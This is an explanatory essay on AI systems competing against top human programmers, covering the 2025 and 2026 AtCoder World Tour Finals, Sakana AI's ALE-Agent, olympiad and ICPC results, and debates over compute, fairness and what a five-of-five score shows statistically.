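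GrandCode shows a similar pattern. Reinforcement learning before the contest raised the number of problems it solved from 7 to 13, out of the 20 hardest in a set of 100. GrandCode can also keep training while it works on a problem, adjusting a small part of the model towards the programs that have done best on that problem so far. This raised the number to 15.

Minaiev's remark about the previous six months also suggests that the model had improved. He thought most of the problems would have been out of reach in January 2026, even though OpenAI could presumably have run many attempts in parallel then too. The harness may have made the difference on D and E, but the system's speed on A, B and C was probably due more to a better model.

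## The Heuristic finals of 2025 and 2026

OpenAI's progress over a year is easier to judge in the Heuristic Division, because the company entered that final in both 2025 and 2026. In 2025 its model narrowly lost to Dębiak. In 2026 its system won by so much that Dębiak thought people would have needed days to catch up.

### The robot problem of 2025

The 2025 final lasted ten hours, from 9 a.m. to 7 p.m. on 16 July. Yoichi Iwata, who oversees AtCoder's heuristic contests, wrote the problem, *Group Commands and Wall Planning*.

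Entrants wrote programs to steer robots across a 30-by-30 grid. Each grid held between 10 and 100 robots, each with its own destination. Before the first move, a program could add walls anywhere and divide the robots into groups. It then gave commands, each of which moved either one robot or a whole group by one cell. A robot stayed where it was if a wall or another robot blocked its way. The aim was to bring every robot to its destination with as few commands as possible. If a robot ended up short of its destination, each cell of remaining distance counted as 100 commands.

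Walls can reduce the number of commands needed. Suppose one robot has to go five cells to the right and another, in a different row, has to go two. Moving them separately takes seven commands. If the program groups them and puts a wall just past the second robot's destination, five commands to the right are enough. The second robot reaches its destination after two commands, and the wall keeps it there while the first robot moves the remaining three cells.

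The savings can be much larger with a hundred robots. Two random cells on the grid are about 20 steps apart on average, so moving a hundred robots one at a time takes about 2,000 commands. But a wall that stops one robot in the right place may block several others. The grid has 1,740 places where a wall can stand, so the number of possible layouts has more than 500 digits. A program had two seconds per grid to find a good layout.

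On each grid, AtCoder gave a program a billion points multiplied by the lowest number of commands any entrant's program used and divided by the program's own number. If the best program used 200 commands, it received a billion points, and one that used 250 received 800 million. AtCoder ranked the programs on 50 grids during the contest. Afterwards it ran each entrant's last program on 2,000 other grids, so the highest possible final score was 2 trillion.

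AtCoder also gave everyone the software that generated the grids, so entrants could make as many practice grids as they wanted and count how many commands a new version of their program saved. They could measure even a tiny improvement, which is useful to an AI that can test a great many changes. In the Algorithm final, by contrast, a failed program for problem D gave little indication of how close it was to being correct.

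### How Dębiak won

All participants used identical hardware provided by AtCoder and had to wait five minutes between submissions, according to heise online's *AI loses in coding duel* (2025). The hardware rule presumably applied to the contest computers, not to the data centre that ran OpenAI's model. The wait limited each entrant to about 120 submissions over ten hours. An AI could write programs much faster than it could submit them, so it had to test most of them privately.

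OpenAI's model ran for the full ten hours without human help. The company did not reveal which model it was, as The Decoder's *An OpenAI AI model finished second in the AtCoder Heuristics World Finals* notes. Heise online describes it as specially adapted and comparable to o3, one of OpenAI's reasoning models at the time.

The model started well and led for most of the day. It briefly lost the lead, regained it, and then fell behind Dębiak for good near the end. Government Technology's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions?* (2025) gives the scores:

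| Entrant | Score | Average per grid, if over 2,000 grids |
|---|---|---|
| Dębiak | 1,812,272,558,909 | 906 million |
| OpenAI's model | 1,654,675,725,406 | 827 million |

These must be scores from the final test, since the 50 grids used during the contest could give at most 50 billion points. Dębiak therefore kept his lead on grids nobody had seen before.

Dębiak finished about 9.5 per cent ahead of the model. On a grid where the best program needed 200 commands, their average scores correspond to about 221 commands for his program and 242 for the model's. Some other entrant, perhaps the model, must have done better than Dębiak on many grids, because a program that was the best on every grid would have scored 2 trillion.

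Dębiak had previously worked at OpenAI, where he helped develop and train OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2. He had also been winning optimisation contests since 2008. *AI 만들던 남자, AI와 맞붙어 이겼다…10시간 승부 가른 '생각의 힘'* (홍, 2026) describes how Dębiak approached the robot problem, drawing partly on his write-up.

He thought a program that designed the groups, routes and walls together would be too complicated to finish in ten hours. So he put the robots in a single group with a fixed route, which left only the walls to choose. His program kept changing the layout of the walls to improve the result, and finally moved, one by one, any robots that had missed their destinations.

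With a single group, one command can move every robot on the grid, and the walls determine where each one stops. Two groups on different routes might do better on some grids, but using one group leaves the program far fewer possibilities to search through in its two seconds. Dębiak also preferred simple solutions because they are quick to write and test, and waste less time if the idea turns out to be wrong.

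He attributed the choice to intuition built over years of contests. He recalled that other finalists covered several sheets of paper with calculations, while he had one sheet with a few scribbles. He credited the AI with a different strength, the ability to try changes in many directions at the same time. He also warned against drawing firm conclusions from a single contest.

Dębiak also said that competing against the model had pushed him to a higher score. This seems likely, because he could see the model's position in the live ranking and spent much of the day trying to overtake it. Without an opponent that good, he might have stopped improving his program earlier, so the winning score of an ordinary contest may understate what the best people can do.

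He had slept about ten hours in three days and was exhausted by the end. The model finished ahead of all the other human finalists. OpenAI called this the first time an AI had reached the top three in a major programming or mathematics competition.

### ALE-Agent wins an online round

Five months later, an AI did win one of AtCoder's heuristic contests. Sakana AI had been entering its system, ALE-Agent, in the regular online rounds with AtCoder's permission. ALE-Agent finished 154th and 21st in two rounds in the first half of 2025.

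Sakana AI's *Towards Automating Long-Horizon Algorithm Engineering for Hard Optimization Problems* reports that ALE-Agent did well in four-hour contests but struggled in those that lasted two weeks. An AI could revise a program about a hundred times in a four-hour contest, while a person might do so a dozen times. But ALE-Agent sometimes failed to fix its own mistakes, or kept polishing parts of a program that hardly affected the score.

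AtCoder Heuristic Contest 058, on 14 December 2025, lasted four hours and had 804 human participants. ALE-Agent made its first submission after two hours and immediately took first place. It then traded the lead with a competitor called yosupo, regained it about half an hour later and kept it until the end. Sakana AI counted 2,654 calls to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and 2,119 to Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, or about 20 a minute over the whole contest. These calls cost about $1,000 of the $1,300 total.

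The contest involved machines that produce apples and machines that build those machines, and entrants had to plan 500 steps of purchases. Iwata explained that the main decision was which series of machines to invest in, and that this decision is hard to change once a plan depends on it.

The difficulty involves simulated annealing, a method that many programs in these contests use. The program starts with a plan and makes small random changes to it. It keeps every change that improves the plan and sometimes keeps one that makes it worse. A common rule is to accept a loss of d points with probability e^(−d/T), where T is a number that the program lowers as time runs out. The program accepts a loss of 5 points about 61 per cent of the time when T = 10, but less than 1 per cent of the time when T = 1. Accepting some losses early helps the program escape a mediocre plan that no single small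 change can improve.

In the apple contest, accepting small losses was often not enough to reach a better plan. Suppose a plan puts everything into one series of machines, but another series would produce more. Moving one purchase to the better series only wastes money, because a single machine there achieves little without the others. The program would have to accept dozens of bad changes in a row before the new plan began to produce more.

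The organisers expected entrants to avoid this trap by writing programs that first compared many rough plans, using a quick method, and then refined the promising ones with simulated annealing. ALE-Agent's program also built a plan first and refined it afterwards, but its second stage included three kinds of large changes besides the usual small ones. Each large change threw out a big part of the plan and rebuilt it.

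The program built and rebuilt its plans with a greedy method, always choosing the purchase that looked best at that moment. A simple greedy method tends to undervalue machines that aren't running yet, since they produce nothing. ALE-Agent valued them as if they already counted, a trick Sakana AI calls "virtual power". This helped the program invest early in machines that would only pay off later.

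Hiroomi Nochide, who wrote the problem and was ranked 24th in the world in heuristic contests, had expected it to be difficult for language models because he thought a high score would require insights from experiments, which such models tend to lack. He was stunned by the result and said nobody had anticipated ALE-Agent's version of simulated annealing when the problem was written. But he did not find the experimental insights he was looking for when he read its logs, and he thought people were still better at the greedy part. He attributed ALE-Agent's win to an overwhelming amount of trial and error, combined with the models' reasoning.

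Iwata was also impressed. ALE-Agent had previously tended to choose methods that the author expected and to do well by implementing them better than most people, but this time it went further. Sakana AI calls ALE-Agent's algorithm novel, and it was new to the organisers, but yosupo, the human who came second, found the same central idea in the same four hours. Iwata noted that yosupo had also used large changes to escape from poor plans. ALE-Agent's advantage seems to have come from how it rebuilt its plans.

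Despite its one win, ALE-Agent was not as strong as the finalists in Tokyo. Sakana AI calculated the agent's rating across all its contests as 2592, which would have ranked it 66th among active competitors. The lowest-rated human in the 2026 Heuristic final was rated 2904. The contest ALE-Agent won was also much shorter than the final Dębiak had won, and the agent had always done best in short contests.

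### The 2026 final

The 2026 Heuristic final lasted two days instead of ten hours, and AtCoder closed submissions overnight. This format should have suited the human finalists if people catch up when they have more time. Understanding AI reports that the organisers also chose a problem designed to help humans.

OpenAI won the 2026 final. Dębiak, who had beaten its model in 2025, wrote that OpenAI had "completely demolished human competitors". He told Understanding AI that people would probably need at least a few more days to match its score, but stressed that this was hard to predict.

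Days are a more informative measure here than points, because a percentage gap in a heuristic contest depends on how the organisers turn results into scores. On the grid in the robot problem where Dębiak's program needed 221 commands and the model's needed 242, the gap is 9.5 per cent under AtCoder's formula. If AtCoder had instead awarded a point for every command saved compared with moving a hundred robots separately, which takes about 2,000 commands, the same programs would have scored 1,779 and 1,758, a gap of 1.2 per cent.

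Dębiak's estimate avoids this problem but is still a guess. If "a few" means three, people would have needed five days to match what OpenAI's system did in two. They might also have run out of ideas before then, since improvements usually get harder to find as a program gets better.

It is unclear how much the choice of problem helped the human finalists. Nochide had expected the apple problem to be hard for language models, but an AI wrote one of that contest's two best programs. The organisers in Tokyo may also have misjudged how hard their problem would be for AI. Still, their choice makes it unlikely that OpenAI won because the problem happened to suit its system.

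Dębiak commented on the event but did not compete. He may have been the top qualifier missing from AtCoder's list of finalists, but AtCoder doesn't say who that was.

OpenAI therefore did not have a rematch with the person who had beaten it, but the field was still strong. It included terry_u16, the runner-up among the humans in 2025, and yosupo, who had come second to ALE-Agent in December. When asked which competitive programmer they respected, yosupo replied that ChatGPT Pro was now on the list. Another finalist, nikaj, gave "Not letting AI win" as the goal for the event.

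Dębiak might have made a difference. He had beaten terry_u16 and the rest of the 2025 field, and his strength was finding a simple approach that others had missed, which can help more than days of small improvements. But he knew his own ability and still made no exception for himself when he estimated that humans would need several more days.

### Did a 9.5 per cent loss become a 93 per cent win?

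The widely shared claim that OpenAI went from losing by 9.5 per cent in 2025 to winning by 93 per cent in 2026 appears to compare two different contests. The 9.5 per cent is Dębiak's margin in the 2025 Heuristic final. The 93 per cent probably comes from the 2026 Algorithm final, where OpenAI's system scored 8,300 points, 93 per cent more than tour1st's 4,300.

The arithmetic is right, but the two percentages measure different things. In the robot problem, a 93 per cent margin would have meant that one program typically needed almost twice as many commands as another, a very large gap between two of the best entrants in the world.

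Large percentage margins are normal in the Algorithm Division because scores jump by the full value of a problem. A finalist who solved only A and B would have had 1,800 points and lost to tour1st by 139 per cent. The winning margin of OpenAI's system also depended heavily on problem E, without which the system would have had 5,800 points and won by 35 per cent. It won by five to three, or 67 per cent, in problems solved.

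The claim also combines two divisions, and OpenAI's record in each looks like this:

| Year | Heuristic final | Algorithm final |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Second, behind Dębiak | No AI entrant |
| 2026 | First | First, with full marks |

OpenAI narrowly lost the Heuristic final in 2025 and clearly won it in 2026, although the problem, the length of the contest and the finalists all changed in between. There is no 2025 result for OpenAI in the Algorithm division, so nobody can calculate how much its margin changed there.

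The claim may understate the improvement, because there is no 2025 Algorithm result to compare with. OpenAI stayed out of that final because its models weren't good enough, and a year later its system solved every problem. A model that solved none of the five problems in 2025 would have lost by far more than 9.5 per cent.

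## The view that humans can no longer win programming contests against AI

Within a year, OpenAI went from not competing in the Algorithm final to winning it, and some observers concluded that people had missed their last chance to beat AI. The newsletter Understanding AI wrote that this was probably the last time humans had "a realistic shot" at beating top AI models in a programming competition. It argued that today's models find impressive, elegant solutions much faster than people do, and that future models will keep improving.

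The claim is about the best AI systems, and it allows for an occasional human win. If the best humans had a 5 per cent chance of winning each contest, few people would call a win in any one contest realistic, but humans would have a 64 per cent chance of winning at least one of the next twenty.

The match in Tokyo supports the claim. The field included Korotkevich and five others from the top eleven of AtCoder's world ranking. The problems were new, so the system could not have memorised their solutions. It won by two problems, and no human solved a problem that it missed. Supporters of this view can also point to OpenAI's earlier contests, where its results improved quickly from a poor start.

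### From the 49th percentile to a perfect score

OpenAI entered o1-ioi in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. OpenAI's own paper, *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), reports that the system competed under the same conditions as the contestants, with ten hours for six problems and up to 50 submissions for each. OpenAI had given the model extra training on hard programming problems, and it wrote 10,000 programs for each part of a problem. The harness chose which to submit by grouping the programs, as GenCluster later did, according to their outputs on 256 random inputs.

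The system scored 213 points out of 600. This put it in the 49th percentile, just short of a bronze medal, according to The Decoder. Its main weakness was choosing what to submit. The model had written enough good programs for a gold medal, but the harness did not select enough of them within the limit of 50 submissions per problem. When OpenAI raised the limit to 10,000, the score rose to 362.14, just above the gold-medal threshold of about 360.

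After the olympiad, OpenAI ran a newer model, o3, on the same problems. It scored 395.64 with 50 submissions per problem, even though it wrote only about a thousand programs for each and OpenAI simply submitted the 50 on which the model had spent the most computation. OpenAI found that o3 often checked its fast programs against slow ones, which nobody had designed it to do.

In 2025 an OpenAI system reached gold-medal level at the olympiad. Sheryl Hsu, a researcher at the company, said it ranked behind only five of the 330 human participants. OpenAI said the system competed in the olympiad's online track for AI systems under the same time and submission limits as the human contestants, with a basic terminal and no internet access.

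About a month later, at the ICPC World Finals in Baku, OpenAI's system solved all twelve problems. The best human team solved eleven, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved ten. OpenAI said its programs went directly to an official ICPC judge, who evaluated them in parallel with the human entries (The Decoder, *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest*, 2025). An OpenAI researcher told the blogger Willison (2025) that its models could compile and test their programs but could not use the internet. Google said that Gemini competed remotely under the organisers' guidance. It started ten minutes after the human teams and had the same five hours. Google's statement, as Willison quotes it, does not specify whether Gemini could run its code.

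| Contest | AI entrant | AI result | Human result for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad, 2024 | OpenAI | 213 of 600 points | Gold medal: about 360 |
| Olympiad, 2025 | OpenAI | Sixth place | Five contestants ahead |
| ICPC World Finals, 2025 | OpenAI | 12 of 12 problems | Best team: 11 |
| ICPC World Finals, 2025 | Google | 10 of 12 problems | Best team: 11 |
| AtCoder Algorithm final, 2026 | OpenAI | 5 of 5 problems | Best finalist: 3 |

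Competitors questioned the ICPC results in a Codeforces thread started by the user jonathanirvings. One wondered what the ICPC's oversight had consisted of. Another suspected that OpenAI's special test environment had given it an easier start than Google's environment, which was closer to the one the teams used. A third asked whether an AI could work out the hidden tests by submitting a huge number of wrong programs. It is very unlikely that either system did this, since OpenAI's made only 20 submissions for its twelve problems and Google's made 17 for its ten. But nobody in the thread knew how many programs either system had written before choosing one to submit.

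One commenter thought ICPC problems had an "AI-friendly" flavour. Benchmarks from the period suggest this was fair, because models were still weak on the hardest problems. *How Prompt Style Affects AI Accuracy and Speed in Competitive Programming* (2026) cites a study by olympiad medallists in which leading models solved none of the hard problems that human experts can solve. The medallists thought the models' good results elsewhere came from precise coding and tool use rather than better reasoning.

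GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, did better but still struggled. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) gives its scores on LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark that sorts contest problems by difficulty:

| Problems from | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2025 | 96.6% | 75.0% | 5.9% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 91.8% | 59.6% | 23.1% |

The same model had an estimated Codeforces rating of 2590, higher than 99.9 per cent of human competitors. A model could therefore beat almost everyone and still fail at most of the problems that separate the very best. The scores also fit Minaiev's remark that OpenAI could not have solved most of the Tokyo problems six months earlier. The earlier results show rapid progress, but Tokyo was the first strong evidence that AI could win a contest as hard as AtCoder's final.

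### Contests since the match

Within about five weeks of Tokyo, an AI system from a different company had outscored the best human at the next big contest, the 2026 olympiad, held in Tashkent in August with nearly 400 contestants. Xu Qiwen of China won, according to Global Times' *China tops medal table at International Olympiad in Informatics* (2026), but scored 37 points less than the Nemotron system that Ginsburg and colleagues ran unofficially. Xu said the first of the two days had not gone well, so a better start might have closed some of the gap.

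The 2026 ICPC World Finals have not taken place yet. ICPC's *Schedule of Events* (2026), a draft from July, put the contest on 19 November in Dubai, but the ICPC website now gives the dates as 4 to 9 April 2027.

More recent evidence comes from an informal test of three public models on two problems from a Codeforces round. The round, on 21 November 2026, was open only to competitors rated 1900 or higher. A Chinese technology outlet ran the test five days later and described the results in NetEase's *冠军熬到109分钟才过的题，GPT 12分钟交对，Claude先写暴力验自己* (2026). The problems were newer than the models' training data, and the models had no internet access.

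The harder problem, E2, is about a two-player game in which each player has pieces of various sizes. On your turn, you may pass or hit one of your opponent's pieces with one of your own, which removes the smaller piece, or both if they are the same size. A player who runs out of pieces loses, and the program has to determine who wins if both play perfectly.

Trying every sequence of moves works only for tiny collections, so competitors need a rule that identifies the winner directly. Suppose you have pieces of sizes 5 and 2 and your opponent has three 4s. Nothing can remove your 5, so you can knock out the 4s one at a time and win. If you have two 5s and your opponent has one 5 and two 4s, your opponent can trade 5 for 5, but you will still have a 5 that nothing can remove. So the player whose biggest piece is larger wins, and if the biggest pieces are the same size, the player with more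 of them wins. The hard case is when the players tie on both size and number.

Of the 519 people in the round, 11 submitted a program for E2, and only the winner, Kevin114514, solved it. The solution came almost 110 minutes into the two-hour contest, after Kevin114514 had spent 39 minutes with only E2 left to solve. Radewoosh, one of the top players missing from Tokyo, came third in the round and failed E2 three times.

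OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra returned a program after 12 and a half minutes, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon after 15 and a half. Both had found the rule about the biggest pieces and a way to settle the remaining cases. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which the testers ran without tools, stopped after seven and a half minutes without returning a solution. It had written a command to create a slow program that would check its guess, but it couldn't run the command. On the easier of the two problems, which 58 people had solved by the end of the round, all three models returned a program in less than ten minutes.

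The conditions favoured the models, which had one problem at a time while the competitors had seven to solve in two hours. The testers did not submit the programs to Codeforces. Instead, they compared the answers to E2 with those of a slow program on ten thousand small cases and found no errors. They also checked that the two models agreed on six large cases, but both programs use the same rule, so they could share a mistake that appears only in large cases.

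Even so, this is a big change from the previous winter. Kevin114514 was rated 3659 before the round, and GPT-5.2 was rated 2590. By the usual rating formula, a competitor rated 2590 would finish ahead of one rated 3659 about once in 470 contests. Less than a year after GPT-5.2 came out, two public models apparently solved a problem that only Kevin114514 had solved, and they did it without a special contest harness.

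### What five out of five can establish

The main objection to the "last chance" view is that it relies heavily on a single contest with five problems, and the AI was stuck on two of them for hours.

Suppose the system had the same chance p of solving any problem of this kind, independently of the others. It would then solve all five with probability p⁵. The usual 95 per cent standard rules out a value of p as too low if it would produce this result less than 5 per cent of the time. The lowest value not ruled out is p = 0.05^(1/5), or about 55 per cent.

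With the point values used in Tokyo, a system that solved 55 per cent of such problems would score more than tour1st's 4,300 points only about 52 per cent of the time.

The problems were not equally hard. The system solved A, B and C quickly, so the uncertainty is mainly about problems like D and E. It solved both, which is compatible with a success rate as low as 0.05^(1/2), or about 22 per cent, on such problems. If it always solved the three easier problems and had a 22 per cent chance on each of the hard ones, it would beat 4,300 points only about 40 per cent of the time. These are the lowest rates compatible with the result, and the true ones are probably much higher. But we can't rule out from the Tokyo score alone that the same finalists would have won most rematches against the same system.

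One reply is to add the results of other contests. The table shows how the lowest compatible rate depends on which problems are counted.

| Problems counted | Solved | Lowest compatible success rate |
|---|---|---|
| D and E in Tokyo | 2 of 2 | 22% |
| All five in Tokyo | 5 of 5 | 55% |
| Tokyo and the 2025 ICPC World Finals | 17 of 17 | 84% |

The last row is only a rough guide, because it combines two systems and most ICPC problems are easier than those in Tokyo. It makes luck an unlikely explanation for OpenAI's results as a whole, but it provides little evidence about problems as hard as D and E.

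Other companies' results also make luck a less likely explanation. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, tested its Seed 2.0 Pro on the 2025 World Finals and four regional ICPC contests from the same autumn. *Seed2.0 Model Card* (2026) reports that the model reached gold-medal level in all five, with eight tries per problem. The model solved 73 per cent of the problems, and a gold medal does not require beating the best team, but it had no tools and no harness to test its programs.

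Companies may publicise the contests that went well and keep quiet about the rest. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* notes that the methods behind claims of gold medals have often been undisclosed. Selective publicity is less of a concern for the Tokyo match, which AtCoder announced in advance and streamed live, so OpenAI could not have hidden a defeat. OpenAI also published its poor result from 2024, and its loss in the 2025 Heuristic final was public.

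A model given few resources can do much worse than a full contest system. *How Prompt Style Affects AI Accuracy and Speed in Competitive Programming* describes a test of GPT-5.5 on three olympiad tasks, with medium reasoning and one try at each. The model had an advantage over the human contestants on only one task. The contestants had five hours and up to 50 submissions per task, so the comparison was uneven and doesn't contradict a claim about the best systems.

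The later results support the "last chance" view more strongly than the score in Tokyo does. The system that got stuck on D and E used a model comparable to GPT-5.6, and OpenAI's best public model is now GPT-6.2 Astra. If the finalists had a realistic chance in July, they would probably have a smaller one today.

### Is there a kind of problem that still favours people?

Choosing problems that seem to suit people has not worked so far, though someone could still argue that people would win with the right kind. One kind that might seem to suit them needs a lot of thought and little code, which is how Dębiak described AtCoder's finals, and E2 was of the same type. The organisers of the 2026 Heuristic final chose a problem meant to help humans, and OpenAI won that final too.

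A more promising candidate might be a problem in which small cases are misleading. AI systems often guess a rule and check it with a slow program, as Claude tried to do with E2. The testers' own slow program could handle at most four pieces per player. A rule that failed only with ten or more pieces would pass every such check, but a competitor who tried to prove it might be more likely to notice the mistake. This is speculation, though. Models can also write proofs, and people often trust small cases too.

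A fair test would need many new problems of the chosen kind, strong human competitors and systems from several companies. If the organisers selected problems by keeping those a model had failed, they should count only new attempts, because some of the failures would be due to chance. A model with a 50 per cent chance of solving each problem would fail about half of them, and would then solve about half of those on a second try.

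The most informative problems are those that only one side solved. If the two sides were equally good, the humans and the AI would be equally likely to solve each of these. In Tokyo there were only two such problems, C and E, and the AI solved both, which would happen a quarter of the time between equal sides. Five in a row for the humans would be good evidence of a human advantage, because it would happen only about 3 per cent of the time between equal sides (½⁵).

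The contest would therefore need far more than five problems, perhaps spread over several days. The ICPC World Finals in April 2027 will have more than 140 teams, but OpenAI's system already solved a full set of ICPC problems in 2025. Any remaining human advantage is more likely to show up on problems at least as hard as AtCoder's D and E.

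## The view that the match was unequal

Both sides had seven hours in Tokyo, but OpenAI's system could do more in each hour than a finalist could. A person works alone and follows one line of thought at a time, so an hour spent on problem D is an hour lost for C. Software can work on all five problems at once and make many attempts at each, so on this view each finalist was competing against something more like a group than an individual. OpenAI has not said how many attempts its system made or what hardware it used.

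The argument goes back to earlier contests. After OpenAI's system solved all twelve problems at the 2025 ICPC World Finals, a user called amluto wrote on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, that so much computing power was like giving a human team a week instead of five hours. Other users pointed out that an ICPC team has only three people, who share one computer. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* makes a similar point about mathematics, where models often write several solutions, grade them and submit the best one. It compares this to several students who work separately, then meet and submit only their best answer. Human contestants would probably score higher too if organisers let them do that.

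The argument has real force when applied to Tokyo, because OpenAI's system beat one tour1st, and a team of two hundred copies would have been much harder to beat. Suppose a hundred copies had each spent the seven hours on problem E, with only a 3 per cent chance of solving it. At least one would have succeeded about 95 per cent of the time. With the other hundred on C at the same odds, the team would have scored full marks about nine times in ten. In practice the odds would be lower, because the copies would tend to get stuck in the same places.

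### What was the same and what differed

| Condition | Human finalists | OpenAI's system | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem statements | Five new problems | The same five problems | Same |
| Starting time | Start of the seven hours | On the same clock, in accounts of the match | Same |
| Judge | AtCoder's server | AtCoder's server | Same |
| Submission limits | No stated maximum; five penalty minutes per wrong program | No separate rule on the contest page | Same |
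| Internet | Not stated on the contest page | None, according to Minaiev | Not disclosed for the finalists |
| Hardware for finding solutions | A contest computer | Unknown number of chips | Different |
| Parallel work | One person | A harness that adds computing; number of attempts unknown | Different, by an undisclosed amount |
| Rest | People tire | Software doesn't | Different |
| Human help during the run | Each finalist competes alone | Not stated | Not disclosed |

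Some of the "same" entries are inferences. AtCoder held the match as part of the official contest and listed no special rules for the AI agent, so the published contest rules presumably applied to it.

The last row may matter most. OpenAI's 2025 model had no human help, but it is unclear from accounts of the 2026 Algorithm final whether OpenAI's staff could step in, for example to tell the system to drop a hopeless approach to D. There is no sign that anyone did. However, even one hint from a strong programmer while the system was stuck would change what the result means. OpenAI could rule this out with a short statement that nobody intervened.

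Claims that people and models had equal hardware usually concern the judge's computers. The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter, quotes a statement that models and humans at the 2025 ICPC finals had identical "hardware specifications". The rest of the statement describes the hidden tests, time and memory limits, and sealed-off environment that the judge uses to run finished programs. Equal judging is valuable because it means a slow program fails on AtCoder's server no matter who wrote it or on what machine. But it doesn't limit how many programs an entrant can write and discard before submitting one, and a data centre helps an entrant produce more of them.

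### Sponsor and contestant

OpenAI also sponsored the event it won. In the previous year's notice, *AtCoder World Tour Finals 2025 Heuristic Announcement*, atcoder_official (2025) presented the sponsorship and the "Humans vs AI" match in the same sentence. On the contest page, AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2025 Heuristic*, OpenAI wished luck to all participants, including its own model.

There is no evidence that OpenAI, the event's sponsor, saw the problems early, and a system that had seen them probably wouldn't have failed at problem D for so long. The organisers don't seem to have favoured their sponsor either, since they chose a Heuristic problem designed to help people and offered a bonus for beating the AI.

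OpenAI's sponsorship could have made AtCoder less likely to impose conditions on it, since an organiser has little reason to press demands on a company that is funding the event. AtCoder could have capped the system's computing power or required OpenAI to publish its logs, but its contest page mentions neither. OpenAI also chose when to compete, waiting to enter the Algorithm final until its models were good enough, while the finalists had to qualify through a year of contests.

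Organisers may be unable to check an AI company's methods. Gregor Dolinar, president of the International Mathematical Olympiad, told the press that his organisation could not validate how the AI models at the Olympiad had worked or how much computing they had used, according to Scientific American. AtCoder could confirm the verdicts in Tokyo, since its own server gave them, but probably not what happened before each submission.

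Other teams have disclosed more about the resources they used. Sakana AI published the $1,300 cost of its winning run in an online round. Ginsburg and colleagues gave the peak number of chips behind their run at the 2026 informatics olympiad and warned readers not to treat the result as an "equal-resource comparison" with the contestants. That warning would also apply to the Tokyo match.

### Why the result might stand anyway

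Defenders of the result can accept most of this. The problems were new to both sides, AtCoder's server decided which programs were correct, and the published rules rank entrants by points and time, with no allowance for effort. The rules don't adjust for differences between people either, so Korotkevich is scored the same way as some rivals who have practised for far less time.

In the Hacker News thread, one user answered amluto with a parody complaint that cars beat horses only because they have so much horsepower. Another replied that a car maker who drove 100 metres faster than the Olympic sprinters would not deserve a gold medal, and that nobody knows how to convert a human time limit into a limit on computing. A third thought the conversion was easy and proposed giving the computer the same hours as the people, to find out whether it can do the job at all before asking about energy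 and speed.

The third user is right about the order of the questions. When cars were new, people did want to know whether one could outrun a horse. But the price matters too, because a car that won the race but cost as much as a railway would have replaced very few horses.

The scores in Tokyo allow a rough check on the pooling argument. The twelve finalists spent up to a combined 84 hours on the problems, and their correct programs together would have scored only 4,300. Twelve different people should also gain more from pooling than twelve copies of a model, which have the same knowledge and the same failings, as a Hacker News commenter observed. However, the finalists weren't working as a team. Many of them presumably spent hours on problems A and B, which a team would have left to one or two members while the rest worked on C and E.

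Running copies in parallel also differs somewhat from having a longer contest. Someone with a week can learn from each day's mistakes, but copies that all start together can't learn from one another unless the harness shares their results. An extra week might not help most people anyway. One commenter, who had trained for months and solved 3 of 12 ICPC problems, doubted that another week would have made a difference. It would probably help the finalists in Tokyo, who are much better.

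### How much can extra computing explain?

OpenAI's system would probably still have won if it had worked on one problem at a time. It worked on several at once, solving A, B and C in about an hour and D after about three. With the same effort on each problem, it would have needed at most three hours for A, B and C and another three for D. It would then have had 5,800 points after about six hours, which would have been enough to win. But if it had tried E before D and got stuck, it might have finished on 3,300 points, behind tour1st.

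Making many attempts at the same problem, however, may have decided the match. The system needed to solve D or E to win, and its early attempts at both failed. If it solved D only because OpenAI could afford a thousand tries, then computing power decided who won, however easily the system solved the other problems.

The best evidence against this is Minaiev's remark that most of the problems would have been out of reach six months earlier, which suggests that the model itself had improved. But the remark doesn't rule out that the earlier model could have solved them with enough computing. If OpenAI's model in January 2026 had a one in 10,000 chance of solving a problem in a single attempt, 10,000 independent attempts would have had about a 63 per cent chance of producing at least one solution.

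OpenAI has since used about 10,000 agents, running for several days, to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, famous mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize, according to MIT Technology Review Japan's *1万のAIエージェントがミレニアム懸賞問題を解決、人間の数学者に残る役割は？* (2026). This cost millions of dollars. There is no evidence that the company spent anything close to that in Tokyo, but it could have.

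The results of Ginsburg and colleagues allow a rough comparison between improving a model and giving it more attempts. On the 2025 olympiad problems, their small model scored 130 before training with one attempt at each problem and 272 with 200 attempts, a gain of about 19 points per doubling. After training, it scored 461 with 200 attempts. At the same rate, the untrained model would have needed about ten more doublings to reach that score, or over 200,000 attempts at each problem. The true number is probably higher, because later doublings usually add fewer points.

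The same tests also show how much multiple attempts contribute. With a single attempt per problem, the best of the ten models the team compared, GLM-5.2, averaged about 396 points, about 42 short of a gold medal. The human contestants weren't limited to one attempt either, though.

In tests, a version of the team's larger model wrote about 84,000 tokens (pieces of words) per attempt, or perhaps 60,000 words. A person talking without pause for five hours, the length of an olympiad session, would say about 45,000 words. Thinking isn't the same as talking, but one attempt is comparable in volume to a contestant's whole session. The team's procedure for the live run provided for 1,800 attempts at each problem.

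OpenAI's system may have worked quite differently. Still, these figures suggest that it needed a much better model than the company had in January, and may also have needed a lot of computing power. Even its quick solution to C could have come from hundreds of simultaneous attempts.

### Three meanings of "beating humans"

People who disagree about whether the match was fair are often asking different questions. One is who gets the best result in a fixed time. OpenAI's system did in this match, and its hardware doesn't change that answer.

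Another question is who gets the best result for a fixed cost. At an assumed $200 an hour, a finalist's time for the match would cost $1,400. If OpenAI's run cost about as much as Sakana AI's, the system beat the humans on cost too. If it cost $1.4 million, the same money would have paid for a thousand finalists. The Nvidia system at the olympiad falls between these two cases. Using its peak of 760 chips throughout both five-hour sessions would come to 7,600 chip-hours, or $38,000 at an assumed $5 per chip-hour. That would pay 19 people $200 an hour for the same ten hours.

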